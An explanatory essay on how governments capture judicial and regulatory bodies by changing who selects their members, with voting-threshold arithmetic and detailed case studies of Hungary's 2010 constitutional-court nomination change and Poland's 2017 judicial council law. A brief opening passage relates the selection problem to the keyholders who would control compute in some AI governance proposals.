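# Changing who chooses judges and regulators, and what it means for choosing AI keyholders

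## Who chooses judges and regulators, and why does it matter?

Most states leave some decisions to officeholders whom the government cannot direct, such as judges, electoral commissioners, central bankers and broadcasting regulators. The usual reason, given in *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth-Branch Institutions* (Kosař, Šipulová and Kadlec, 2024), is that governments have a conflict of interest in these decisions. A government that wants to stay in office may be tempted to interfere with an election or print money to win it. But somebody has to choose the officeholders, and the people who care most about the choice are often those the officeholders are supposed to check.

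A selecting body is any committee, council, parliament or person with a formal part in choosing judges or regulators. *Guarding the Guardians* (Garoupa and Ginsburg, 2008), a comparative study of how countries select judges, starts from the premise that nobody can count on judges to decide neutrally if they depend on whoever appointed them. Not all appointed judges are dependent in this way, and one with a long and secure term may well disappoint the politician who picked her. Even then, a selecting body can look for candidates who already share its views. When Kosař and colleagues interviewed members of the council that governs Slovakia's judges, several judges admitted that they would never visibly vote against the politician who had nominated them. Capture means gaining lasting control of a formally independent body through the choice of its members, so that it serves those it should check.

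Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would give several people or states a compute key each, a cryptographic key whose signature is needed to run specified hardware. Like judges and regulators, these keyholders will die, resign or finish their terms, and whoever picks enough of their successors could control the hardware without stealing any keys.

### The stages of a selection

Screening determines who may be considered, through an examination, a vetting committee or a list of qualifications. Nomination puts a candidate forward, and appointment gives the candidate the office. Mid-term vacancies may have a separate rule. In some bodies the remaining members choose the replacement, which is called co-option.

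Control of one compulsory stage, meaning one that nobody can take office without passing, can be enough to control the result. Suppose a screening committee of government loyalists must approve every applicant, and a neutral president then appoints someone from the approved list. The president's neutrality does little good, because everyone on the list already suits the government. If instead the committee is neutral and the president is partisan, much depends on the length of the list. The president can pick the friendliest of five candidates, but can only accept or refuse if the committee sends one.

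Ireland had something close to the second arrangement at the time of *Judicial Appointments* (2007), a survey by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. A commission approved the candidates, but political considerations could still determine which of them was appointed. The Venice Commission is therefore less concerned with whether a head of state formally appoints judges than with how freely the head of state can choose them. It does not object to a president making the appointments if the president must choose from an independent council's list and may reject its proposals only in exceptional cases.

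But the power to reject candidates is weaker than the power to choose them. Someone who can only reject candidates gets their way only if an empty seat hurts the other side more.

### Who does the choosing

The simplest arrangement is executive choice, in which a president, a minister or the cabinet makes the appointment. In Sweden, for example, the government appoints judges. The Venice Commission accepts that this can work in older democracies, where legal culture and tradition restrain ministers, but it would worry about a new democracy adopting it.

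Parliaments choose officeholders too. South Africa's National Assembly has the decisive part in choosing the country's human rights commissioners and auditor-general, and Slovakia's parliament elects a Public Protector of Rights for five years. An ordinary vote lets whichever parties hold a majority make the choice, so many constitutions require a supermajority, a larger share of the vote such as two thirds. This is meant to make the governing parties choose someone the opposition can accept. The Venice Commission opposes having parliaments vote on ordinary judges at all, because bargaining between parties may count for more than merit. It treats constitutional judges differently because they can annul the laws of an elected parliament and so have a greater need for democratic legitimacy of their own.

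A third arrangement is the judicial council, a body usually made up of judges and others that selects or proposes judges and often manages their careers. France set up the first in 1946. Garoupa and Ginsburg estimate that over sixty percent of countries had some form of council by 2008, up from ten percent thirty years earlier. Councils were meant to take the selection of judges out of party politics, but they raise the same question about who selects the council's members.

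Kosař and colleagues sort councils into four types, largely by who chooses their members. In one type, judges choose most of the members. In another, politicians choose them. In the next, the legislature, the executive and the judiciary each choose a third. In the last, outside bodies such as the bar, law schools or an ombudsman also take part, and non-judges dominate the membership. These are ideal types, and most real councils mix features of several.

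Judges can hold most of the seats on a judicial council without controlling it, because politicians may choose its members. Twelve of the twenty members of Spain's council are judges, but parliament elects those twelve from lists that judges and their associations propose. Croatia's council had seven judges, two attorneys and two professors at the time of an assessment that the Venice Commission quotes. The minister of justice could propose all eleven, and parliament elected them. Such differences between councils may help explain why Garoupa and Ginsburg found little relationship between having a council and the quality of a country's judges.

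Mixed commissions resemble councils, but they usually only screen or nominate candidates. The commission in the US state of Missouri has seven members: the chief justice, three lawyers elected by the bar and three laypeople appointed by the governor. In some states with this type of plan, the commission sends the governor a list of names to choose from. The commission for England and Wales began selecting judges in 2006. When Garoupa and Ginsburg described it, it had fifteen members: seven judges or magistrates, two practising lawyers and six laypeople, including the chair.

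### Counting the votes

Whenever a group makes the decision, control depends on how many members vote together and how many votes are needed. If the group has *n* members and needs *q* votes to choose someone (the selection threshold), a bloc that holds *c* seats can choose alone when *c* is at least *q*.

If all *c* members of the group refuse, *n − c* votes remain, and the choice fails if that number is smaller than *q*. So a group can block if *c* is at least *n − q + 1*. The smallest such group is the blocking minority.

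Suppose a commission has nine members and needs six votes to nominate a regulator. Any four members can block a nomination, because only five votes would remain. If the government has five seats and the opposition has four, the government has a majority but still needs at least one opposition vote to nominate anyone. The opposition cannot nominate anyone alone either. The table shows small changes that would end this balance.

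| Change | Members | Votes needed | Government seats | Seats needed to block | Can the government choose alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | No |
| One opposition seat passes to the government | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| The government gains one new seat | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| The threshold falls to five | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Five votes are enough after a failed first vote | 9 | 6, then 5 | 5 | 4, then 5 | Yes, after a delay |

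In every case but the second, the opposition keeps all four of its seats but still loses its power to block. The number of extra seats the government needs depends on how the law is worded. If the law fixes the threshold at six votes, one is enough. If it requires "two thirds of the members", the threshold rises as the commission grows, and the government needs three extra seats, which give it eight votes out of twelve. If the law counts only the members present, rather than all members, an absence does not count as a vote against, and an opposition that walks out may let the government reach the threshold.

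The last row of the table shows a fallback rule, which decides what happens when the normal selection fails. Such a rule may go unused for years and still affect the bargaining from the start. A government that knows five votes will be enough next month has no reason to look for a sixth today. Other fallback rules pass the choice to a court or a president, or leave the old member in place until there is agreement on a successor. If the old member stays, the side that prefers that member gains from every failed vote.

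A supermajority rule without a fallback can lead to a long deadlock. The mandate of Spain's judicial council expired in 2018, and the two main parties did not agree on its renewal until 2024, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils*. Conclusions from a 2022 Council of Europe round table call for both a supermajority that involves the opposition and an effective way out of deadlock. It is hard to write a way out that the majority cannot simply wait for. When Georgia adopted a new mechanism for filling vacant posts on its election commission, the Venice Commission named it as a major concern and called the amendments clearly insufficient to ensure consensus.

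The same arithmetic applies to a whole parliament. In a 150-seat parliament with a two-thirds rule, 100 members can choose and 51 can block, so a government with 90 seats needs ten votes from other members. The rule no longer provides this protection if one party wins 100 seats, because that party can then choose alone.

All of this assumes that the members of a group vote together and that their influence depends on their votes, but neither is certain. Garoupa and Ginsburg note that judges may dominate a council even when they are a minority, partly because the other members rely on the judiciary for information. Counting seats shows who can force or stop a decision, but it may miss who persuades the others.

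### Why change the selector?

A government that dislikes a court's rulings can change who selects judges, wait for the sitting judges to leave in the ordinary way, and fill their places with people it prefers. Removing the judges would be more conspicuous and would give them a grievance and a legal claim. When Hungary lowered the mandatory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, more than 200 of them had to retire early, and the European Commission took the country to the European Court of Justice and won in 2012.

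Such a rule also looks procedural. In *Safeguarding the independence of judicial systems in the face of contemporary challenges*, Margaret Satterthwaite (2024), the United Nations' independent expert on judges and lawyers, describes two kinds of reform that are warning signs of court capture. One is changing appointment rules to give politicians more influence, including changes to how members of a judicial council are chosen. But she accepts that states have a right, even a duty, to repair justice systems that work badly, and that such a change does not prove capture. A government trying to capture the courts can therefore present the change as a repair. If it wants parliament to elect the judges on a council, it can cite Spain as a precedent.

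Changing who chooses judges may not take a large majority. Of the 121 countries with judicial councils in Garoupa and Ginsburg's data, 28 had constitutions that did not mention the council or gave no detail about its membership and powers. Ordinary law filled the gap, and a simple majority can usually change it. In June 2026 Satterthwaite presented principles for judicial appointments to the UN Human Rights Council and urged states to look for gaps in their own systems, as Mink (2026) reports in *The Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges Proposes Principles*.

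Changing who selects judges is also attractive to a government because it affects every later appointment, while forcing out one judge opens only one seat. The change even affects appointments that fall due after the government has lost office, unless its successor manages to change the rule back.

The drawback of taking over the selecting body is that it can be a very slow way to change a court. If a court has nine judges serving nine-year terms, with one term ending each year, a party that takes over the selecting body will need five years to fill a majority of the seats, which is longer than many parliaments last. With life appointments, nobody can say how long it would take. The change is faster where many terms end together.

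Anyone who wants quick control of a court therefore has to create vacancies, which is the second kind of reform on Satterthwaite's list. *Comparative court packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) distinguishes expanding a court, emptying it and swapping its members. Expanding or purging a court lets a newly captured selector appoint judges at once, but it gives up much of the quiet that made capturing the selector attractive. Satterthwaite notes that a government can also act without appointing new judges. It may take greater control over the choice of chief justices and court presidents, or abolish empty seats if it expects more independent judges to fill them.

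## How did Hungary remove the opposition's say over constitutional judges?

Hungary's Constitutional Court opened in January 1990, as communist rule was ending, with the power to annul laws that breach the constitution. Parliament has only one chamber, the government normally controls it, and the president is weak. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, therefore describe the court as the most important institution for keeping the balance of powers. In 2010 a new government changed how candidates for the court were nominated, without removing any judges or changing how parliament voted on candidates.

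### Two steps that required agreement

Until then, a nominating committee proposed candidates for judge. Each parliamentary group, meaning the organised MPs of one party, had one member on the committee, whatever the group's size. Parliament then voted, and a candidate needed the votes of two thirds of all 386 MPs, or 258.

Halmai's *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary* explains that a candidate needed a majority of the parties in the committee and then two thirds of the members in the full vote. A government with 55 percent of the seats, or 212 MPs, and two of the five groups would have needed a third group to nominate anyone and then 46 more votes to elect them. Small opposition parties might win together in the committee, but they would fail in the full vote. Neither side could elect a judge alone, so they had to look for candidates both could accept.

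A government without two thirds of the seats had to negotiate with the opposition to win the full vote, and the committee mostly made that negotiation happen earlier. Only the committee prevented a government with two thirds from choosing judges alone. Before 2010, the only government with that majority was a coalition of Socialists and liberals, between 1994 and 1998. Kovács and Tóth note that the coalition sometimes passed laws requiring two thirds without seeking the opposition's consent, but the nominating committee was still in place when the coalition left office.

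### The amendment of July 2010

In April 2010 an alliance of Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, and the smaller Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP) won 263 seats, five more than it needed for two thirds. Six weeks after the second round of voting, a parliamentary committee was already discussing a bill to replace the nominating committee. A single Fidesz MP, Márta Mátrai, introduced the bill. *Testimony* (Scheppele 2013), given to a US commission on European security, points out that private members' bills like this one escaped the public consultation that government bills required.

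The opposition was slow to see what the bill meant for the court, or at least slow to act on it. According to the Hungarian parliament's minutes for 8 June (Országgyűlés, *Jegyzőkönyv*, 2010), the only amendment then before the committee concerned a different clause, on how to prepare a new constitution.

The version of the bill that parliament passed on 14 June let a committee of eight MPs nominate constitutional judges and did not specify which parties the MPs should come from. President László Sólyom, who had been the first president of the Constitutional Court, sent the bill back. He agreed that the existing procedure had not worked well but objected to leaving nomination to parliament alone.

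The Socialists turned his objection into a counter-proposal, the Országgyűlés' *Zárószavazás előtti módosító javaslat* (2010). Three nominators would take turns as seats fell vacant: a parliamentary committee split equally between government and opposition, the national judicial council, and the president, who would first consult the law faculties. If a nominator named no one within fifteen days, or parliament rejected its candidate, the right to nominate would pass to the next. The constitutional affairs committee rejected the proposal by 19 votes to 2 on 28 June, in a 35-minute meeting that also covered a civil code, police law and family benefits.

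Gárdos-Orosz, in *Alkotmánybíróság 2010–2015*, a study of the court over those years, dates the final amendment to 5 July 2010. Under the amendment, the parties appointed the members of the nominating committee, in Kovács and Tóth's words, "according to their share of seats in parliament". Electing a judge still required the votes of two thirds of all MPs.

### Who could choose alone?

The 2010 parliament had five party groups. The governing alliance had two of them, because Fidesz and KDNP had run on a joint list but formed separate groups. The other three belonged to the Socialists, with 59 seats, the far-right party Jobbik, with 47, and the green party LMP, with 16. There was also one independent MP. The alliance had 68 percent of the seats in parliament but would have had only 40 percent of the seats on the old nominating committee.

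| In the 2010 parliament | One member per group | Members in proportion to seats |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share of the nominating committee | 2 of 5 | About two thirds |
| Can the government nominate alone? | No | Yes |
| Can the three opposition parties together block a nomination? | Yes | No |
| Can the government elect a nominee alone? (258 votes needed) | Yes, with 263 | Yes, with 263 |
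| Can all the other MPs block an election? (129 votes needed) | No, with 123 | No, with 123 |

The last two rows are the same under both rules. The two-thirds vote stopped protecting the opposition as soon as one alliance won two thirds of the seats, before any change to the constitution. The amendment removed the only remaining step at which the government needed somebody else's support. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ, 2011) called the old committee the last brake on a two-thirds majority.

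This was a fairly weak check, because the governing alliance needed the support of only one of the three opposition groups. The Socialists, the largest opposition party, had no veto of their own, since the government could have gone to Jobbik or LMP instead. But it would still have had to offer that party something, perhaps a different candidate.

After July 2010, the governing majority could choose constitutional judges without opposition support. Gárdos-Orosz (2011) observes that the same two-thirds majority now decided both nomination and election, so the real selection took place at nomination and the full parliament voted only on people the majority already supported. Kovács and Tóth argue that the larger governing party could nominate candidates without even its own coalition partner. The 2019 nominating committee fits their reading, since a candidate needed eight votes to be nominated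 and Fidesz alone had eight places on the Speaker's list of members (Országgyűlés, *az Alkotmánybíróság tagjait jelölő eseti bizottság tisztségviselőinek és tagjainak megválasztásáról*, 2019).

### The first appointments

Two of the court's eleven seats had been empty for two years when the rule changed. On 19 July 2010, two weeks after the amendment, the new nominating committee sent parliament eight names (Országgyűlés, *Javaslata az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak megválasztásáról*, 2010). The majority then filled both seats, and Halmai writes that it did so without consulting the other parties.

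The next round, in the summer of 2011, had five seats to fill because parliament had enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and one more term had ended. (Parliament had also restricted the court's power to review budget and tax laws.) This time the nominating committee sent exactly five names.

The Országgyűlés' *Jegyzőkönyv* (2011) records two objections at the start of the hearing of the five candidates on 21 June 2011. György Ipkovich, a Socialist, complained that the nominating committee had excluded the opposition's candidates the day before, without a hearing. András Schiffer of LMP said that the committee had met for about ten minutes with no real debate, and that one person was dictating whom to elect. Both men walked out before anyone could answer.

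István Varga, the Fidesz MP who chaired the nominating committee, replied that Schiffer had arrived late to that meeting, that nobody there had objected to the procedure, and that everything had been lawful. His colleague in the chair added that opposition groups had supported many of the candidates. All of this may be true, but it does not address the complaint about power, because the Socialists and LMP would have lost the vote even if they had come on time and objected.

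Egon Dienes-Oehm, one of the five candidates, openly thanked KDNP for recommending him and Fidesz for accepting the recommendation. He had also been on the list of eight in 2010. Béla Pokol, another candidate, openly thanked Fidesz for proposing him. A third, István Balsai, was a Fidesz politician. He had chaired the meeting that rejected the Socialist counter-proposal in June 2010, and three weeks later he had signed the first list of nominees as chair of the new nominating committee. The committee backed him with 17 votes and two abstentions.

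When the new constitution came into force in January 2012, parliament had chosen seven of the fifteen judges under the new procedure. According to Halmai, these judges became a majority in April 2013, when parliament elected an eighth. Jobbik supported that candidate, while the other opposition parties protested. The four extra seats helped the alliance choose most of the court in less than three years.

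The two-thirds vote mattered again for a while after Fidesz and KDNP lost their two-thirds majority through by-elections in 2015. The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court* reports that they needed LMP's votes to elect four judges in November 2016. But because the government still controlled the nominating committee, LMP could only reject candidates or bargain over them, not nominate its own.

### Was there a case for the change?

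Fidesz described its election victory as a revolution through the ballot box and a clear mandate for profound change, as Lundgren and Fischerová (2013), in *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary*, reported to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The electoral system had enlarged an already large victory. Fidesz's alliance won 52.7 percent of the vote, which in a strictly proportional parliament would have given it about 203 seats, 55 short of two thirds. Scheppele adds that Fidesz did not campaign on changing the constitutional system. Lundgren and Fischerová argue that even a party with two thirds of the seats has a duty to seek consensus. Moreover, any government able to amend the constitution alone will have won a big election, so if the mandate argument were valid, no such government would need the opposition's consent for the judges who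 review its laws.

Proportionality is a more serious argument. Under the old rule, LMP's 16 MPs had as much weight on the nominating committee as all of Fidesz's MPs. Giving each group equal seats also rewards parties for splitting up. KDNP's separate group already gave its alliance with Fidesz a second seat on the committee. Two more friendly groups, if parliament's rules had let them form, would have given the alliance four of seven seats.

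But a proportional committee could still have needed opposition votes to nominate a judge. On a committee of fifteen, the alliance would have had about ten members, so a rule requiring twelve votes would have kept the opposition involved. The June minutes do not record anyone on the government's side offering such a compromise.

In the Országgyűlés' minutes for 28 June 2010, Róbert Répássy, a state secretary at the justice ministry, gave a different reason for rejecting the Socialist plan. He argued that as long as parliament elected the judges by two thirds, candidates nominated from outside parliament would be a constant source of conflict. He cited earlier nominations for ombudsman and for president of the Supreme Court. His argument has some force against letting the president or the judicial council nominate, but it doesn't justify taking away the opposition's equal places on the old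 committee, whose members all came from parliament.

The remaining possible reason for the change was the court's empty seats. The parties had failed for two years to agree on two judges, and Fidesz, then in opposition, was one of those parties. Mónika Lamperth, presenting the Socialist amendment, accepted that the old procedure had been ineffective and suggested that each side consider its own share of the blame. Yet Répássy, the government's representative, insisted that the court had always been able to do its work and that the existing way of nominating judges did not endanger that work, though he conceded that the court's quorum had once been at risk. If he was right, the vacancies were a poor reason for changing the constitution within three months of an election.

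Narrower fixes were available, though each had a flaw. Under the Socialist plan, a deadlock in the nominating committee could not have lasted, because the right to nominate would have passed to the next nominator after fifteen days. But a government with two thirds of the seats could have voted down the first two nominators' candidates and waited for the president's turn. The same two thirds could also elect the president, and Scheppele notes that by the time of the new constitution, Fidesz had named the president. The plan would have slowed the government down and made its choices more visible, but it would not have guaranteed the opposition a say.

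Another solution was to let a judge stay until parliament elected a successor. The same majority adopted this rule in its 2011 law on the court, according to Gárdos-Orosz, and repealed it in 2013 because it conflicted with the new constitution. Such a rule keeps the court's seats filled without changing who nominates judges, but it can cause confusion when several terms end together. In a 2011 motion to parliament, MPs warned that if the parties then agreed on only one new judge, nobody would know which of the old ones had to leave.

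Such a rule could not have filled the two seats already empty in 2010. To fill those, the alliance had enough votes in the full parliament but needed one more in the nominating committee, from any of three parties.

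## How did Poland take the choice of council members away from judges?

Law and Justice (PiS), a Polish conservative party, won the presidency in May 2015. That October the party and its allies won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Amending the constitution takes two thirds of the votes in the Sejm, or 307 if every deputy votes, so PiS could not change the constitution as Fidesz had in Hungary. In December 2017 it used an ordinary law to change who elects most members of the body that nominates Polish judges.

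### Twenty-five seats

The communist government and the opposition agreed to create the National Council of the Judiciary during their round-table talks in 1989. The Council evaluates candidates for every type of court except the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the Sejm elects. The President of Poland appoints judges to all the other courts, but only from the candidates the Council proposes.

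The constitution fixes the Council's membership. The table follows the history of the reform given in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Grzęda v. Poland* (2022).

| Members | Seats | Who chose them before the 2017 law | Who chooses them under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | Assemblies of judges | The Sejm |
| Presidents of the two highest courts | 2 | Members by virtue of their office | No change |
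| Deputies | 4 | The Sejm | No change |
| Senators | 2 | The Senate | No change |
| Minister of justice | 1 | Member by virtue of office | No change |
| The President's appointee | 1 | The President | No change |

Parliament had chosen six of the 25 members and now chose 21. Counting the minister and the President's appointee, the political branches went from filling eight seats to filling 23. Judges still held 17 of the seats.

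The old elections were indirect and represented the courts unevenly. Eight of the fifteen seats went to the regional courts, the middle tier. The Supreme Court, the appeal courts and the administrative courts had two each, and the military courts had one. According to the *Final Opinion on Draft Amendments to the Act on the National Council* (2017), by the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE/ODIHR), this gave fairly wide representation but left out the district courts, the lowest tier.

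### "From among the judges"

Article 187 of the constitution states that the Sejm elects the four deputies and the Senate elects the two senators. It states only that the fifteen judges are "elected from among the judges" of the various courts. It leaves the manner of electing members to ordinary law.

This gap in the 1997 constitution drew little attention for almost twenty years. Assemblies of judges had elected these members under a 1989 law, and new laws in 2001 and 2011 kept that arrangement. In 2007 the Constitutional Tribunal wrote that the constitution provided for judges elected by judges. In March 2017 the government introduced a bill to give the vote to the Sejm. Four weeks later the minister of justice, who was also Prosecutor General, asked the Tribunal to strike down parts of the existing election rules.

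On 20 June 2017, a panel of five judges ruled that the rules gave judges at different levels unequal chances of election. It also held that the elected members had to serve one joint term, whereas until then each judge's four years had run separately. The panel rejected the 2007 view, reasoning that the constitution settled who could be elected but not who elected them, so parliament could decide.

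The joint term mattered almost as much as the change in who elected the judges, because it let a new majority in the Sejm fill all fifteen judges' seats at once instead of as they fell vacant. The Venice Commission criticised the joint term because members elected by different parliaments are more likely to differ in their politics.

In 2007 and June 2017, the Tribunal had no law before it that gave the choice to parliament, so both panels were commenting on a question they did not need to answer. Two of the five judges in 2017, including the one who drafted the judgment, held seats that the previous Sejm had already filled with other people. The Tribunal upheld the new law in March 2019, largely repeating the 2017 reasoning. The new Council had brought that case, and Poland's ombudsman asked the Tribunal to drop it because the Council was only seeking confirmation that the law was valid.

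The wording of Article 187 leaves room for the panel's reading because it does not say who elects the Council's judges. But the National Council of the Judiciary (2017) drew the opposite conclusion from this omission in an opinion on the government's first draft. It argued that the constitution expressly gives the Sejm the power to elect the Constitutional Tribunal, so the drafters would presumably have been just as explicit if they had wanted the Sejm to elect the Council's judges. Poland's Supreme Court added in 2020 that parliament does not acquire a power merely because the constitution does not give it to anyone else. This second argument is weaker, because Article 187 lets parliament write the election rules.

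The number of seats is harder to explain away, because it would be odd to guarantee parliament exactly six seats on a body that protects judges from politicians and then let a simple majority take fifteen more. The drafters also knew in 1997 that judges were electing these members, and nothing in the text suggests that they wanted to stop it. The gap in the text looks more accidental than deliberate, but it was enough to let a government that could not amend the constitution, but had a sympathetic panel at the Tribunal, take the choice away from judges.

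### From the President's bill to the law

Parliament passed the government's first version in July 2017. After large protests, President Andrzej Duda, who had been the PiS candidate, vetoed it. In September he proposed his own bill, which still had the Sejm elect the members but required three fifths of the votes. According to the reasons attached to the bill, parties outside the majority should have a part in the choice (Prezydent Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o Krajowej Radzie Sądownictwa oraz niektórych innych ustaw*, 2017).

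Duda then needed a fallback rule in case the parties could not agree. The Visegrad Group (2017) reported that he first wanted to choose the members himself, but that would have required a constitutional amendment. He instead proposed that each deputy vote for only one candidate and that the candidates with the most votes win. The bill's stated aim was to stop the Council's composition from depending only on the current majority. The ombudsman's office, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2017), also understood the rule as a way to get members from several parties' lists onto the Council.

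The fallback would probably have split the seats between the government and the other parties. If all 460 deputies had voted and the parties outside the government had coordinated, the government's 235 deputies could have given eight candidates at least 29 votes each, and the other 225 could have given seven candidates at least 32 each. Neither side could have won another seat by spreading its votes across more candidates, so the result would have been eight to seven. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, still thought that the fallback increased the risk of politicised members. That concern was reasonable, because each member would have owed the seat to a party, though not all to the same one.

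The final law did not include the one-vote rule. Radio Kraków's *Sejmowa komisja rozpoczyna trzydniowe prace nad prezydenckimi projektami o KRS i SN* reported that Duda had discussed the election of members with Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of PiS. Under their preliminary compromise, an absolute majority would be enough if the three-fifths vote failed. Agence Europe's *Venice Commission and human rights commisioner criticise attacks on independence of judiciary* reported that the Sejm passed the law on 8 December, just as the Venice Commission was publishing its criticism. The law also ended the terms of the sitting judge-members early.

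### The new procedure

The official text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o Krajowej Radzie Sądownictwa oraz niektórych innych ustaw* (2018), sets out the following steps:

1. A group of at least 2,000 citizens or 25 serving judges puts a judge forward as a candidate.
2. Each party group in the Sejm picks up to nine names from these candidates. If the groups pick fewer than fifteen in total, the Presidium of the Sejm (the Speaker and deputy speakers) adds the missing names from the remaining candidates.
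3. A Sejm committee reduces the names to a list of exactly fifteen. The list must include at least one choice of every group that made any, provided that the group existed early in the parliamentary term.
4. The Sejm votes on the list as a whole. The list passes with three fifths of the votes cast, if at least half of all deputies are present.
5. If the list fails, the Sejm votes on the same list again, and an absolute majority of the votes cast is enough.
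6. If that vote fails too, the procedure starts again.

Duda's bill had not included the party groups' picks or the committee's list, which each gave politicians a chance to remove candidates before the vote. Because the vote was on a single list, the opposition also could not accept ten of the judges and refuse the other five.

The table uses the seats that the parties won in 2015 and assumes that every deputy votes.

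| | First vote (three fifths) | Second vote (absolute majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to elect the list | 276 | 231 |
| Votes needed to block it | 185 | 230 |
| Can the government's 235 deputies elect it alone? | No | Yes |
| Can the other 225 deputies block it together? | Yes | No |

In the first vote the government needed 41 deputies from other parties. Kukiz'15, an anti-establishment party, had 42. The remaining opposition parties (Civic Platform, Modern and the Polish People's Party) had 182, three short of a blocking minority, so the opposition's veto would have depended on Kukiz'15 even without the fallback to a second vote. With the fallback, if every deputy outside the government had voted against the list, they would only have delayed it until the second vote, and the government would not have had to change any names.

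An opposition walkout would have helped the government. The law counts only votes cast, so 235 votes amount to three fifths once 69 deputies stay away. The government also had enough deputies to meet the quorum of half the Sejm on its own.

The opposition did keep the limit of nine names for each party group. If the other groups took part, up to six of the fifteen places could go to their candidates, although the committee's majority could still decide which ones. Six judges would not have controlled the Council, however. PiS also had a majority in the Senate, so it could add the six parliamentary members, the minister and the President's appointee to its nine judges, giving it 17 of the 25 seats.

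### Eighteen candidates

Of Poland's about ten thousand judges, eighteen stood for the fifteen seats, and none of them were sitting members. Groups of judges nominated seventeen of the candidates, and a group of citizens nominated the other. Most judges and several opposition parties boycotted the process. On 6 March 2018 the Sejm elected all fifteen judges in one vote, by the three-fifths majority, so it did not need the fallback.

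Thirteen of the new members came from district courts, one from a regional court and one from a regional administrative court. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, was told that most of them were seconded to the justice ministry or were court presidents whom the minister had recently appointed. According to GRECO's report, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes, the same had reportedly been true of the previous Council's judges. So these jobs alone do not prove that the new members were closer to the government than the old ones.

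The minister told the Senate in January 2020 that his side had proposed "judges who we thought were willing to co-operate with the judicial reform".

The boycott did not stop the selection, because the law required so little support from judges. A candidate could be nominated with the signatures of 25 judges, a quarter of one percent of the profession. According to the reasons for Duda's bill, a judge could sign for more than one candidate, so in principle the same 25 judges could have nominated everyone. The only routine check on the judges' signatures was that the minister of justice had to confirm the signatories were judges.

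Duda's bill would have made the nominations public without exception. The final law required the Speaker to publish them without their attachments, which included the lists of supporters, so the public could not see who had signed. The European Court of Human Rights' *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (2021) recounts the resulting dispute. An opposition MP asked for the lists on 25 January 2018. The head of the Sejm's administration refused on 27 February, a week before the vote. An administrative court overturned the refusal, and in June 2019 the Supreme Administrative Court rejected the Sejm administration's final appeal.

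A month later the head of the data protection office issued two decisions that the lists should stay confidential after all. He made one of them in response to a request from a member of the new Council, identified in the judgments as M.N. A Warsaw court quashed both decisions in January 2020, and the lists appeared on the Sejm's website on 14 February. By then the members had served almost half of their four-year term.

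M.N. had a personal interest in the matter. He had said publicly that he signed his own endorsement list, and four judges stated that he had used endorsements after the signers withdrew them. The Speaker had received notice of the withdrawals six weeks before the vote. Whether they counted was arguable, because Duda's bill, according to the reasons published for it, made no provision for cancelling a signature. The Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless treated the withdrawals as effective, and it observed that candidates had also signed for each other. A candidate with fewer than 25 valid signatures should not have been on the list of candidates, but the deputies who voted had no way to check.

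### Was there a case for parliament?

The government argued that the old system let judges choose the people who chose judges and gave the public too little influence. Duda also argued that Poles did not trust their courts. The concern about judges' control had some basis, since judges held two thirds of the old Council, and the Venice Commission itself warns that self-governing judges may look like a closed group that protects its own interests.

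The old Council replied that elected politicians already had plenty of influence. They filled eight of its seats, the President made every appointment, and parliament wrote the laws that judges apply. The Council was defending its own members' positions, but it also described a new danger, which was that a judge who wanted a second term on the Council would have to please the politicians who decide on it.

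The government also argued that district judges deserved representation. They did, and ODIHR agreed that the rules should reflect all levels of the courts more fairly. But parliament could instead have let every judge vote for the fifteen members, which the Council's opinion mentions as an accepted model. The majority also did not insist on balance between the courts. Under the law, the Sejm should consider the different types and levels of court "to the extent possible". Kukiz'15 proposed deleting those words, but the justice committee's report to the Sejm (2017) recommended rejecting the amendment. The fifteen members elected in March included nobody from the Supreme Court, the appeal courts or the military courts.

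ODIHR and the Council were commenting on the government's first version, which also split the Council into two chambers and gave the one dominated by politicians a near-veto over new judges. Duda's bill dropped that plan, so some of their harshest criticisms do not apply to the final law. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Draft Act amending the Act on the National Council* (2017) is the better guide because it deals with Duda's bill. It concluded that political nominees would dominate the Council even if the opposition elected several members, and it recommended that judges continue to elect the fifteen. The final law was less generous than the bill the Commission assessed, because it included an absolute-majority fallback that was not in the text Duda submitted.

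The government also pointed to Spain, where parliament elects the twelve judges on the judicial council. Spain shows that a European democracy can let parliament choose these members, although, like Poland, it does not meet the usual European standard that judges should elect at least half of a council. But the comparison does not show that the Polish rules were harmless, because the two systems differed. In Spain the largest parties have to agree on the members, so disagreement could leave the old council in place for years, whereas the Polish government could lose the first vote and win the second with the same list. Spain's candidates also come from judges and their associations, while in Poland a judge could get onto the list with the signatures of 2,000 citizens and no support from other judges.

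The government could have made a better comparison with countries like Sweden, where the government appoints the judges. The Venice Commission accepts that arrangement in older democracies, but it notes that Poland, like almost all new democracies, had chosen a council instead. ODIHR similarly warns that a rule borrowed from one country may not work in another with different institutions and political culture. Under Poland's constitution, the Council was meant to protect judges from the government, but the 2017 law let the government's own majority choose fifteen of the Council's members without anyone else's consent.

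## How else have governments changed who does the choosing?

In Hungary the opposition lost its equal places on a nominating committee, and in Poland judges lost their vote for the council that nominates judges. Other governments have changed who selects in ways that look smaller on paper, some for better reasons. In each case, what matters is whose agreement the government needed before and after the change.

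### One seat out of three in India

India's Election Commission runs national and state elections under a chief commissioner and two others. The constitution lets parliament pass a law on how to choose them, but for over seventy years parliament did not, and the president appointed commissioners on the advice of ministers. In March 2023 the Supreme Court created a selection panel. PRS Legislative Research's *A law passed by Parliament could help improve Supreme Court’s Election Commission* explains that the panel consisted of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition in the lower house and the Chief Justice, and was to operate only until parliament passed a law.

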